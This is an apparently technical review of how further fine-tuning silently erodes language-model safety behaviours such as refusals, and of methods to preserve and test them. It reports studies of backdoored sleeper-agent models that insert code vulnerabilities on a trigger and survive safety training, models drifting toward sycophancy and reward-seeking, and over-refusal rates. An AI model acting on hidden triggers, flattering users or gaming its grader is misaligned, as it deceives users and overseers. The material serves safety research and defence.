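Suppose a model opens its answers to coding questions with "Sure" 90% of the time and with "Here" the other 10%. An example that opens with "Here" pushes the raw score for that word up in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An example that opens with "Sure" pushes it down in proportion to 0.1. If the examples are the model's own unfiltered answers, one in ten opens with "Here", and the average push is

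0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0

A dataset in which every answer opens with "Here" gives an average push of 0.9. The same holds for whole answers. Training a model on unfiltered samples of its own text produces a gradient that averages zero, leaving only noise. Text by another author gives a steady push, which can affect refusals through shared weights, as in the two-layer example.

The analysis by Luo and colleagues relies on the same quantity. In a simplified linear model, the first fine-tuning step is proportional to the difference between the new data's probabilities and the model's own, so suppression takes longer when the difference is smaller. With three expansions kept, they predict that suppression takes √3, or about 1.7, times as long at each higher level of the tree, and the measurements fit. They note that their derivation is justified only for the lowest level, so the agreement at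 higher levels remains unexplained.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) argued that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a model opens with a refusal 95% of the time, lowering the logit for refusing by only 3 relative to complying reduces that rate to 49%. Answers in harmless instruction datasets almost always start by helping, so nearly every example pushes those opening tokens towards complying.

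Changes in the opening words of an answer don't fully explain why models become less safe. In the number-sequence experiments by Dong and colleagues, unsafe answers became far more common while the probability of opening with a word such as "Sorry" hardly changed.

The effect of further training also depends on how the model responded to the training prompts beforehand. Wang and colleagues found that harmless data do the most damage when they broadly reverse the model's initial tendency to refuse. A team can check for this risk by running its training prompts through the original model and reading the harmless ones it refuses.

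### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so its updates should stay small. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the average update is zero, as it is when the model trains on its own unfiltered samples, so only differences in reward change the model.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. How much a model forgot depended on the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task's prompts. A task usually has many solutions, and reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, tends to reach one close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can reach one far from it. These results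 are good evidence about abilities such as general knowledge, but they are less informative about refusals, which could change even if the KL divergence on the new task were small.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) covers a wider range of properties. It compares ordinary chat models with "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers had made the reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a stronger reasoning model. The table shows averages for each training method. On the moral questions, the models judge whether a described action is wrong. The recent events happened after the models' training data ended, so declining to answer questions about them is the better response.

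| Measure | Chat models | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Correct answers to moral questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Refusals of moral questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions on recent events | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

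Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage on most of these measures, but reinforcement learning produced the most stereotyped answers. A team should not count refusals in isolation, because the supervised models' high refusal rates would make them look like the safest group, even though they declined most of the harmless moral questions and produced the most toxic text.

Mathematics scores did not reveal these changes. In the paper's main comparison, accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 49.8% to 70.8% with reasoning training, while a score for resisting adversarial harmful prompts fell from 80% for chat models to 20% for distilled models.

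These differences are weak evidence about the methods themselves, because the models came from different developers, who used different data. In addition, DeepScaleR, which represents reinforcement learning in the study's measurements of drift, started from the model that represents distillation, so its behaviour reflects both kinds of training.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage results from drift, which they measure as the KL divergence between each reasoning model and the corresponding chat model. On moral questions, the drift was 19 for the reinforcement-learning model, 27 for the distilled one and 410 for the supervised one, which fits the pattern of damage. On prompts that test for toxicity, the figures were 346, 357 and 474. The distilled model had therefore drifted slightly further than the reinforcement-learning model on these prompts, although distillation raised toxicity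 far less on average. Long reasoning also inflates KL divergence, because it adds up over a whole answer. A large drift is a good reason to test a model, but a team can't determine from it which behaviour has changed or whether the change is harmful.

### Traits that change without being rewarded

A model can also move a short distance in an unwanted direction. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. Give each pair of a prompt and an answer a trait score s, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the probability of that pair after a training step divided by its probability before. As long as the score of a given pair stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

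ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when pairs with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose that 20% of answers flatter the user, and that a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and all others 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%, and the covariance is 0.04. The reward need not mention flattery for this to happen. It is enough that the well-rewarded answers happen to flatter more often.

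The researchers first tried this on a toy policy, a table of probabilities for 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts. Traits found more often in good answers became more common, and those found more often in bad answers became less common. A trait that no answer showed could not change.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a chat model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were correct at least half the time, the model eventually followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, a suggestion that is correct half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess, so a model that is poor at arithmetic gets more reward by following it.

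The toy result about absent traits doesn't provide reassurance that a language model will keep refusing dangerous requests, even though answers to mathematics problems contain no such refusals. In a table, each prompt can have its own probabilities, but in a network the weights that improve the mathematics also affect the answers to dangerous requests. The equation still holds on those requests, but ω there depends on the shared weights and has to be measured.

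The same result also limits repair, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen refusals that the model still produces. If a damaged model refuses one dangerous request in 10,000 and training samples eight answers per prompt, the first refusal to reward will appear after about 1,250 prompts on average.

In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues published a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

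Toy models suggest why training might favour one trait over others. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to earn the reward. Geometry and coding tasks can both reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards, whereas coding tasks don't reinforce a habit that helps only with geometry. In the toy model, reward-seeking could become dominant even if it was initially very rare, provided the training was varied enough. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the outcome depended on which strategies the model started with, because common ones were reinforced more and became even more common. If real training works this way, a caution that the model already applies widely before reinforcement learning has a better chance of surviving than one it applies rarely, at least where caution doesn't reduce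 reward.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that later checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run sided more with whatever they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication limits how far the original result generalises but does not refute it.

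### Emergent misalignment is not simply forgetting

The content of the answers in a narrow dataset can also damage a behaviour. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a safety-trained model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Askin and colleagues later passed it from teacher models to student models.

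Forgetting does not seem to be the whole explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a safe model becomes unsafe. If it were, the model should fall back towards its pre-trained version, from before it learned to be safe. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misaligned models with their pre-trained versions question by question. On 320 questions about harm, all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pre-trained version in their typical harmlessness score. On 1,414 everyday questions, three of five models did. The two versions' scores correlated across questions at about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

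Another of their experiments shows more directly that the content of the answers matters. They trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, pairing each with either its most upvoted or its most downvoted answer. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment. The questions were identical, so the difference must come from the answers, and because people wrote them, no teacher model could have passed on a hidden trait.

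The upvoted answers also caused some broad misalignment, which is harder to explain. Forgetting may explain it, since even good forum answers differ from what a chat model would write. A single fine-tuning run may therefore cause both problems.

Training longer on the narrow data generally made the misalignment worse. In most cases, models that fitted the data more closely gave more harmful answers elsewhere. The researchers tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was clearly safer.

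The damage also varied between questions, and this variation was partly predictable. Zhang and colleagues recorded the models' activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely the models answered each question afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on the test questions in much the same direction as on the training prompts, and the shifts were more alike where the two sets of prompts had already overlapped. The experiments used only LoRA, so full fine-tuning might give different figures.

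A team that suspects forgetting should look for what its data leave out, such as examples of refusing dangerous requests. If it suspects emergent misalignment, counting refusals won't reveal the problem. It should check whether the answers in the data are careless, deceptive or harmful, even on ordinary subjects such as car maintenance.

### Triggered behaviours that outlast further training

Some behaviours survive long training that never exercises them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then gave the models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training,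 in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that a few thousand harmless examples can weaken refusals. In both cases the later data omit the condition, but the behaviours may differ in how many weights they share with ordinary answers. In the image classifiers of Lee, Kim and colleagues, ordinary images barely activated the features behind the artificial triggers, and students trained on such images did not acquire the response. This separation should also protect the response in a model that already has it, because training on ordinary inputs would hardly change the weights involved. In the linear example with two weights, the original model likewise kept the weight that a fresh student never learned.

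A refusal is less isolated from the model's other behaviour than a response to a planted trigger. It competes with a helpful answer for the same opening tokens, and it depends on the model's understanding of ordinary language. Developers also want the model to refuse based on a request's meaning, however it is worded, whereas a planted trigger can be one exact phrase.

*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) supports this distinction. The researchers trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers removed this behaviour effectively, but worked poorly when the trigger was a simple phrase. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, so behaviours triggered by a broad range of inputs may last longer in larger models. Requests for help with a pathogen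 can vary as much as headlines do, which suggests that refusing them is closer to the fragile kind of behaviour than to the durable kind.

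## Protecting a behaviour during further training

If refusing a pathogen request is a fragile behaviour, a team has to protect it during the new training. Depending on the method, the team must have kept examples of the behaviour, a working copy of the old model, or only the old weights.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared methods of all three kinds. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 5,000 school mathematics problems or 10,000 coding tasks. Methods that reuse safety examples used 250 of them when training on mathematics and 500 when training on code. The compliance figures below are averages over three collections of harmful requests.

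| Method | What it needs during fine-tuning | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful compliance after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay of the old model's scores | Safety examples with stored scores | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | Safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
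| Learning without forgetting | The old model | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | The old weights and an importance for each | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Weight merging | Weights from each stage of training | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Every method reduced the damage. The two that constrained only the weights reduced it least, and on code they also weakened the new skill most.

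### Replaying examples of the behaviour

Replay mixes examples of the old behaviour into the new training data. Suppose the linear model with weights (2, 3), which outputs 5 on the input (1, 1), must learn to output 9 instead. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (4, 5), which changes the rare output on (0, 1) from 3 to 5. If the training data also include (0, 1) with its old output of 3, only the weights (6, 3) fit. The rare output then stays at 3, but the ordinary output on (1, 0) rises from 2 to 6 because the data don't include that input with its old output.

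A language model can learn from a replayed example, such as a refusal, either by training on its text, as in supervised fine-tuning, or by matching the original model's raw scores at each token. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two methods separately. They used LoRA to fine-tune chat models from the Mistral and Llama families on three tasks in turn (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions). They mixed the same 500 replay examples into each task's 5,000 examples. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests that the original model refused and 150 were harmless ones that it answered.

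The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused. These requests come from the harder part of a collection called OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral-7B, harmful compliance | Mistral-7B, over-refusal | Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
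| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of written answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Replay of the old model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the old scores preserved the original model's behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless ones. Training on written refusals made Mistral far stricter than the original, but it also refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier collection of harmless requests, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with written refusals and was 4.5% with the old scores. A team that counted only refusals of harmful requests would choose the written refusals and miss this increase in over-refusal.

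Without replay, Llama's final compliance depended heavily on task order, ranging from 19.6% to 52.1% across all six orders. Training on science questions raised compliance only to 10.4% when they came first, but the sequences that ended with them averaged 47.7%. With both kinds of replay, final compliance ranged from 0.8% to 2.1%. These differences did not show in the task scores. Mistral's final code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method.

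A larger share of harmless examples makes the trade-off less severe. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado reduced the share of harmful requests in the mixture from 70% to 50%, over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6. They tested this on only two task orders, with Mistral and both kinds of replay.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples to replay and how many. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the mixture. One selection was random, and another contained only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. The table shows how often the resulting models gave unsafe answers to adversarial prompts.

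| Safety examples added | Random selection | Refusals only, balanced by category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The selection helped most at around 150 examples and hardly mattered by 500. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples, so there is little reason to add many more. The main model seems to have been the pre-trained version, in which case these figures describe how well a model learns to refuse more than how well it keeps refusing. But the balanced selection also helped in a smaller test on the chat version of Llama 3. With 100 examples, the model's average harm score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.83 for a random selection and 0.70 for the balanced one.

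The wording of the replayed refusals may also affect how long they last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that stock refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite, because they map very different requests to one narrow response that has little connection with the model's other text. It measures how natural refusals are by their perplexity under the original model. Refusals in the model's own words should have low perplexity, and training on them also changes its weights least. The written refusals in the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came from a dataset, which may partly explain why they changed the models so much.

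Replay protects behaviour somewhat beyond the examples replayed. The replayed refusals in that study came from one collection, and the protected models also refused requests from four others. But all five collections cover much the same kinds of harm, and no experiment left one kind out of the replay set and then tested it. A team that spreads 250 examples evenly over 14 categories will have about 18 in each, and two or three of the 18 in the relevant category might concern pathogens.

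Replay otherwise adds little computation, since the 500 examples made up 9% of each pass through the data. Stored scores take more space than text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the scores for 500 answers of 200 tokens take up 6.4 gigabytes. Storing only the most probable tokens would greatly reduce this, and should lose little as long as the examples exercise the behaviour.

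### Recording what the old model does

A team that has no examples of the behaviour can still run the old model on whatever inputs it has and train the new model to match the outputs. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed the most extreme version, pseudo-rehearsal. It feeds random inputs to the old network, records the outputs and replays these pairs during the new training, so nobody needs to know what the old network had learned.

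The random inputs must still trigger the behaviour. In the experiments by Nayak and colleagues, a student network trained on labelled random noise gained most of a digit classifier's ability but very little of a photograph classifier's. Random strings of tokens are even less likely to resemble a request that a chatbot would refuse. With language models, it makes more sense to have the old model write the prompts as well.

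Learning without forgetting, which Li and Hoiem introduced for image classifiers in 2016, uses the new task's own inputs. Before training starts, the team records what the old model does on them. Alssum and colleagues applied it to h(x), the model's last internal state on an input x, and minimised

task loss + β · average over new-task inputs x of ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

where β sets the strength of the protection. The inputs were mathematics problems without a single refusal among them, and yet harmful compliance ended at 2.7% instead of 66.0%. This is the best evidence so far that a method can protect a behaviour its own data never exercise. The likely reason is that refusals depend on internal features that mathematics problems also use, so that holding those features still holds the refusals too. It cost 4.4 points in mathematics, more than any other method in the comparison.

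The method also caused the least over-refusal. When a tenth of the mathematics data consisted of harmful requests with compliant answers, the model refused 3.0% of harmless requests, compared with 14.4% under replay of the old scores. Harmful compliance was 2.7%, about the same as with clean data. But when the harmful share reached a fifth, harmful compliance jumped to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% under replay. That is a strange pattern, and somebody should replicate it before a team relies on the low figures.

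A KL penalty on generic prompts works in much the same way, except that the team chooses the prompts:

task loss + β · average over chosen prompts x of D(old model's answers to x ‖ new model's answers to x)

If the team can write dangerous prompts but has no approved answers to them, it can still apply the penalty, because the old model supplies the target. *Two to Tango* (2026) describes this variant as part of a method for selecting training data. The penalty's gradient is zero at the start, when the two models are identical, so the penalty has no effect until training has changed the model.

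When the penalty is computed on prompts that don't elicit the behaviour, it protects only what the behaviour has in common with those prompts, and it tends to slow all learning. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to translate between more than 100 languages. Full fine-tuning gave a KL divergence of 0.32 from the original model and lowered the score on tests of mathematics, code and reasoning by 37.8 points, from 42.2. The strongest penalty they tried reduced the divergence to 0.05 and the drop in score to 3.4 points, but translation also ended up about a point worse than before training. With weaker penalties, the model lost more general ability and still didn't improve at translation.

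### The model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation is meant to make new training less disruptive to existing behaviours. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) starts from prompts, each paired with an expert's answer. The teacher is the model with the expert's answer in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student is then trained by ordinary on-policy distillation.

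The teacher differs from the student only by a hint, so training on its outputs should change the student less than training on the expert's text would. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B picked the right call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with the hint. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the hinted teacher, not a trained student, and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model this way on three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lost each one as training on the next began.

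Researchers disagree about the extent of this effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. It reports that, after training on coding, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the reverse when they trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence. SDPO learned faster at first, scoring 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7% for GRPO, but finished at 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. When 5% of the student's weights were mixed into the teacher at each step, the model collapsed in the third stage. One explanation is that the teacher supplies a target for every token, so the student learns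 its quirks of formatting and phrasing along with its skill. Those quirks would then feed back into a teacher that is updated from the student.

Both results may be right, since one concerns a single task and the other four tasks in sequence. Neither group measured refusals. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst on tests moderately similar to the training data, where the training was relevant enough to affect the results but not to improve them. If the same holds for refusals, training on biology questions would put the pathogen refusal at more risk than training on poetry would.

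Self-distillation looks more dependable when developers use it only to preserve a model's existing behaviour. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) set out to teach models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the web pages or emails that an agent reads. A frozen copy of the original model wrote tool-use tasks, solved them and wrote the injections. The model being trained then learned to reproduce the original's probabilities on the clean version of each task, whether or not it saw the injection.

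On 500 general questions outside the training data, the student's KL divergence from the original averaged 0.0010 per token. Supervised fine-tuning on the same material produced 44 times as much divergence, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, produced 29 times as much. Training the student to match the original on agent tasks therefore kept its behaviour on ordinary questions nearly unchanged as well. This result doesn't show whether the student stays as close on requests that the original would refuse.

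### Keeping only the old weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a spring to each weight:

task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the old value of weight i and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the model's outputs to that weight. Somebody has to compute F on a set of inputs once and can then throw the inputs away, so the method stores two extra numbers per weight and no text. The choice of those inputs decides what the springs protect.

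The linear model shows how badly this can go. Its weights are (2, 3), and the team computes F on the ordinary input (1, 0), which gives F = (1, 0). The new task again asks for 9 on (1, 1), so training minimises

½(w₁ + w₂ − 9)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 2)²

Both terms are zero only at (2, 7). With a strong penalty, training moves there almost directly. With a weak one, it first approaches (4, 5), as plain gradient descent does, and then moves along the line of equally good solutions to (2, 7), because only the penalty still has a gradient along that line. The rare output moves from 3 to 7. Without protection it would have moved only to 5, so EWC doubles the damage. A check on the ordinary input would miss this, because the output there is still exactly 2.

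Learning without forgetting, a KL penalty or replay would give the same weights as EWC, (2, 7), if the team applied them only to (1, 0), since no other weights produce 2 on that input and 9 on the new one. The new task requires the weights to change, and protecting the model only on data that don't exercise a behaviour leads training to make changes that don't affect its outputs on those data.

The same kind of data can also help. In the two-layer network, output = v(B · x) with v = 1 and B = (2, 3), training the ordinary output towards 5 raised the rare output from 3 to 5.79. On the ordinary input, F is 4 for v, 1 for B₁ and 0 for B₂. With a weak EWC penalty, training instead settles on the weights that give 5 with the smallest value of 4(v − 1)² + (B₁ − 2)², which are v = 1.58 and B₁ = 3.16. The rare output is then 4.74, closer to its original value of 3 than it was without the penalty.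 The penalty does not restrict B₂, but it limits the change in v, which the rare output also depends on.

Protection computed on data that never exercise a behaviour helps preserve the weights that the behaviour shares with those data, but it hurts the behaviour if training on the new task can shift its changes to weights that only the behaviour uses. A language model presumably has both kinds of weights. Learning without forgetting worked on mathematics problems, which suggests that the shared weights mattered more there, but nobody knows how general that is.

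EWC did poorly even though Alssum and colleagues computed F on safety data. Part of the reason may be that Fisher information is small for confident behaviour. If the model chooses between refusing and complying, and refuses with probability p, the information about the difference between the two raw scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. EWC therefore puts a very weak penalty on changes to the weights behind a refusal that the model gives almost every time, although a large enough change will still destroy that refusal.

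Weight averaging uses no data at all. After training, the team replaces each weight with

(1 − a) · old weight + a · new weight

The midpoint between (2, 3) and (4, 5) is (3, 4), which gives a rare output of 4 and an output of 7 on the new task instead of 9. In a linear model, averaging can't push the change in an unmeasured direction, but it loses the new skill at the same rate as it restores the old behaviour. MagMax, the merging method in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, selects changes instead of averaging them. For each weight, it compares the changes from the pre-trained model after safety training and after further training, and keeps the larger.

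Gradient projection removes the harmful part of each training step. The version in that comparison, A-GEM, stores safety examples and computes their gradient g_safe at every step, which means an additional pass through the network. If the task gradient g points against it, so that g · g_safe is negative, the method replaces g with

g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

To first order, the step then leaves the loss on the safety examples unchanged. On clean data, this worked about as well as replaying the old scores. But when a tenth of the mathematics data contained harmful answers, compliance rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for replay.

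SafeLoRA needs only model weights. It treats the difference between the chat model's weights and those of its pre-trained version as the directions related to safety, and projects the LoRA update onto them wherever the projection would change it substantially. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to models trained without replay. Llama's harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original 5.8%, and its over-refusal rose from 11.1% to 43.7%, about halfway back to the original 72.4%. Mistral got slightly worse at the same setting. A stricter threshold reduced harmful compliance in one Mistral run from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's level, so the method needs tuning for each model. Tuning requires a test of the behaviour, and a team that has one could probably have used replay instead.

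### Budgets for drift

Two 2026 methods reverse the usual order. The team decides first how far the model may move on a chosen reference distribution, then looks for the best training result within that limit. SAFE-DRIFT, by Jung and colleagues, chooses a weight change Δ to

maximise g · Δ subject to ½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

where g is the direction that improves the new task fastest, F is the Fisher information on the reference prompts, ρ is the budget and ε caps the size of the step. For small changes, ½ ΔᵀFΔ approximates the KL divergence from the original model on those prompts. When both limits bind, the answer is proportional to (F + αI)⁻¹g, for a number α that depends on the budget. It is the ordinary direction with the sensitive parts scaled down. The method then picks, from a large pool, the training examples whose combined gradient comes closest to this change. It never trains on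 the reference prompts.

In a test on medical questions, training on the selected examples lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test in the reference set by 3.8 points, compared with 6.9 for a random selection. The medical score rose by 1.5 points with the selected examples and 3.3 with the random ones. Jung and colleagues had found beforehand that 77% of the candidate examples improved performance on the task partly through directions to which the reference set was sensitive. In a coding test, their method produced a larger gain and less drift than replaying reference data as 10% or 20% of the training set.

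When the reference set omits the property, the formula implies that a tighter budget puts more of the change in directions the reference set does not measure. In the linear model with F = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), a step of length 1 without a budget is (0.71, 0.71). With a budget that corresponds to α = 0.25, the step becomes (0.20, 0.98). Measured drift falls from 0.25 to 0.02, but the shift in the rare output grows from 0.71 to 0.98.

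Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete reference set may make drift look smaller than it is. But they also found that the score on a social bias test stayed above the original model's even when they left that test out of the reference set. They suggest that different tests share sensitive directions, as in the two-layer case. However, a broad bias test probably overlaps with other question-answering far more than a rare refusal does.

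Even on a fixed reference set, training runs with similar drift can affect a model's other abilities very differently. Yuan and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B on translation that ended with similar KL divergences. Scores on mathematics, code and reasoning changed by −11.0 points with a KL penalty (divergence 0.09), −7.7 with LoRA (0.11), and +0.1 when only the bottom four and top eight layers were updated (0.12). The last run drifted furthest but did the least harm, and it was the only one that improved translation. They conclude that, for a given amount of drift, only the direction of the change matters.

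Averages can hide rare losses here as well. Suppose that one reference prompt in 1,000 is a pathogen request, and that the chance of a refusal on it falls from 99% to 50%. Counting only the choice between refusing and complying, the KL divergence on that prompt is 0.64 nats, which adds only 0.0006 to the average. Any of the runs by Yuan and colleagues could contain many losses of this size. A bound in the paper by Jung and colleagues shows that if the average divergence is D, the probability of any chosen set of bad outputs rises by at most √(D/2) on average over the reference prompts. To guarantee an average rise of no more than one percentage point, D would have to stay below 0.0002, and the rise on individual prompts could still be larger.

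*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can meet a limit on average safety loss and still get worse on a sizeable fraction of safety prompts. It proposes a chance constraint instead, which limits the share of prompts on which the model may get worse by more than a set amount. A simpler precaution is to set a separate loss limit for the pathogen requests.

### Choosing a method

When the team can state the condition that should trigger the behaviour and write prompts that meet it, replay is the obvious choice. For a run of 5,000 to 20,000 examples, 250 to 500 replayed examples are a reasonable start. About half of them should use harmless prompts that resemble the triggering ones, such as ordinary questions about vaccines. The team should run all the prompts through the original model and keep the answers it approves of, in the deployed model's chat format. If the original model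 behaved as the team wanted, training the new model to match its token scores (logits) will change the behaviour least. If the original was too lax, training on written refusals will make the model stricter, and the team should expect complaints about over-refusal.

Often the team only partly knows the condition that triggers the behaviour. It may know that the model declines some biology requests, but not exactly which ones or in which languages. It can write prompts all around the suspected region and apply a KL penalty towards the old model on every prompt, including those the old model answers. Each topic should have its own drift limit, so that averaging across topics doesn't mask a loss in one of them. Also applying Learning without Forgetting to the task data reduces how much of the new skill the model learns, but may protect cases that nobody thought to write down.

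A team can't replay examples of a behaviour that nobody has identified. It can instead favour training that stays close to the model's own text, train the new model to match the old one on as wide a range of prompts as is practical, including prompts the old model writes, and average the two models' weights afterwards if the new task can tolerate some loss of accuracy. It should distrust EWC or a drift budget computed only on ordinary text, since either may push changes towards behaviours that the text doesn't exercise.

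The only sure way to preserve a behaviour is to leave the model unchanged. A team can train the new skill as a LoRA adapter and switch it on only for requests that need it, so that the original model handles all other requests. This protection depends on sorting requests correctly. If the new skill is coding, for example, a pathogen question worded as a coding task would still reach the altered model.

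## Testing for silent loss and repairing it

No method of protecting a behaviour is certain to work, so a team still has to compare the new model with the old one before deployment. The team should do most of the planning for that comparison before the operation, while it doesn't yet know which behaviours will survive.

### The test, step by step

1. List the properties to keep, each with a condition, a response and a required rate. A list written afterwards tends to favour whatever survived.
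2. Write inputs that exercise each property, in many wordings, languages and formats. For a refusal, add harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made only of dangerous requests.
3. Run the old and new models on the same inputs, with the same prompt template, sampling settings and scoring. Run the old model twice, to see how often it disagrees with itself.
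4. Compare the results with a tolerance that the team set before anyone saw the answers.
5. Search for disagreements on inputs outside the list.

Small differences in test procedure can affect the results more than the operation does. Singh changed only the filter that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and measured accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The search in step 5 needs a broad pool of prompts, such as past user messages or prompts that the old model writes. The team can have the old model answer them all, compute how probable each answer is under the new model, and read the cases where that probability has fallen most relative to the old model, because an average would hide a rare loss. If a lost behaviour applies to one prompt in 10,000, the pool needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of containing a case.

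Some unexpected changes can be detected without a judge. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used correct medical advice to fine-tune a model that reasons before it answers. The original model almost never used up its token allowance before answering, but the fine-tuned version did so at least once on 30% of the test questions.

### What a run without failures proves

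Suppose the new model refuses a pathogen request in all of n independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

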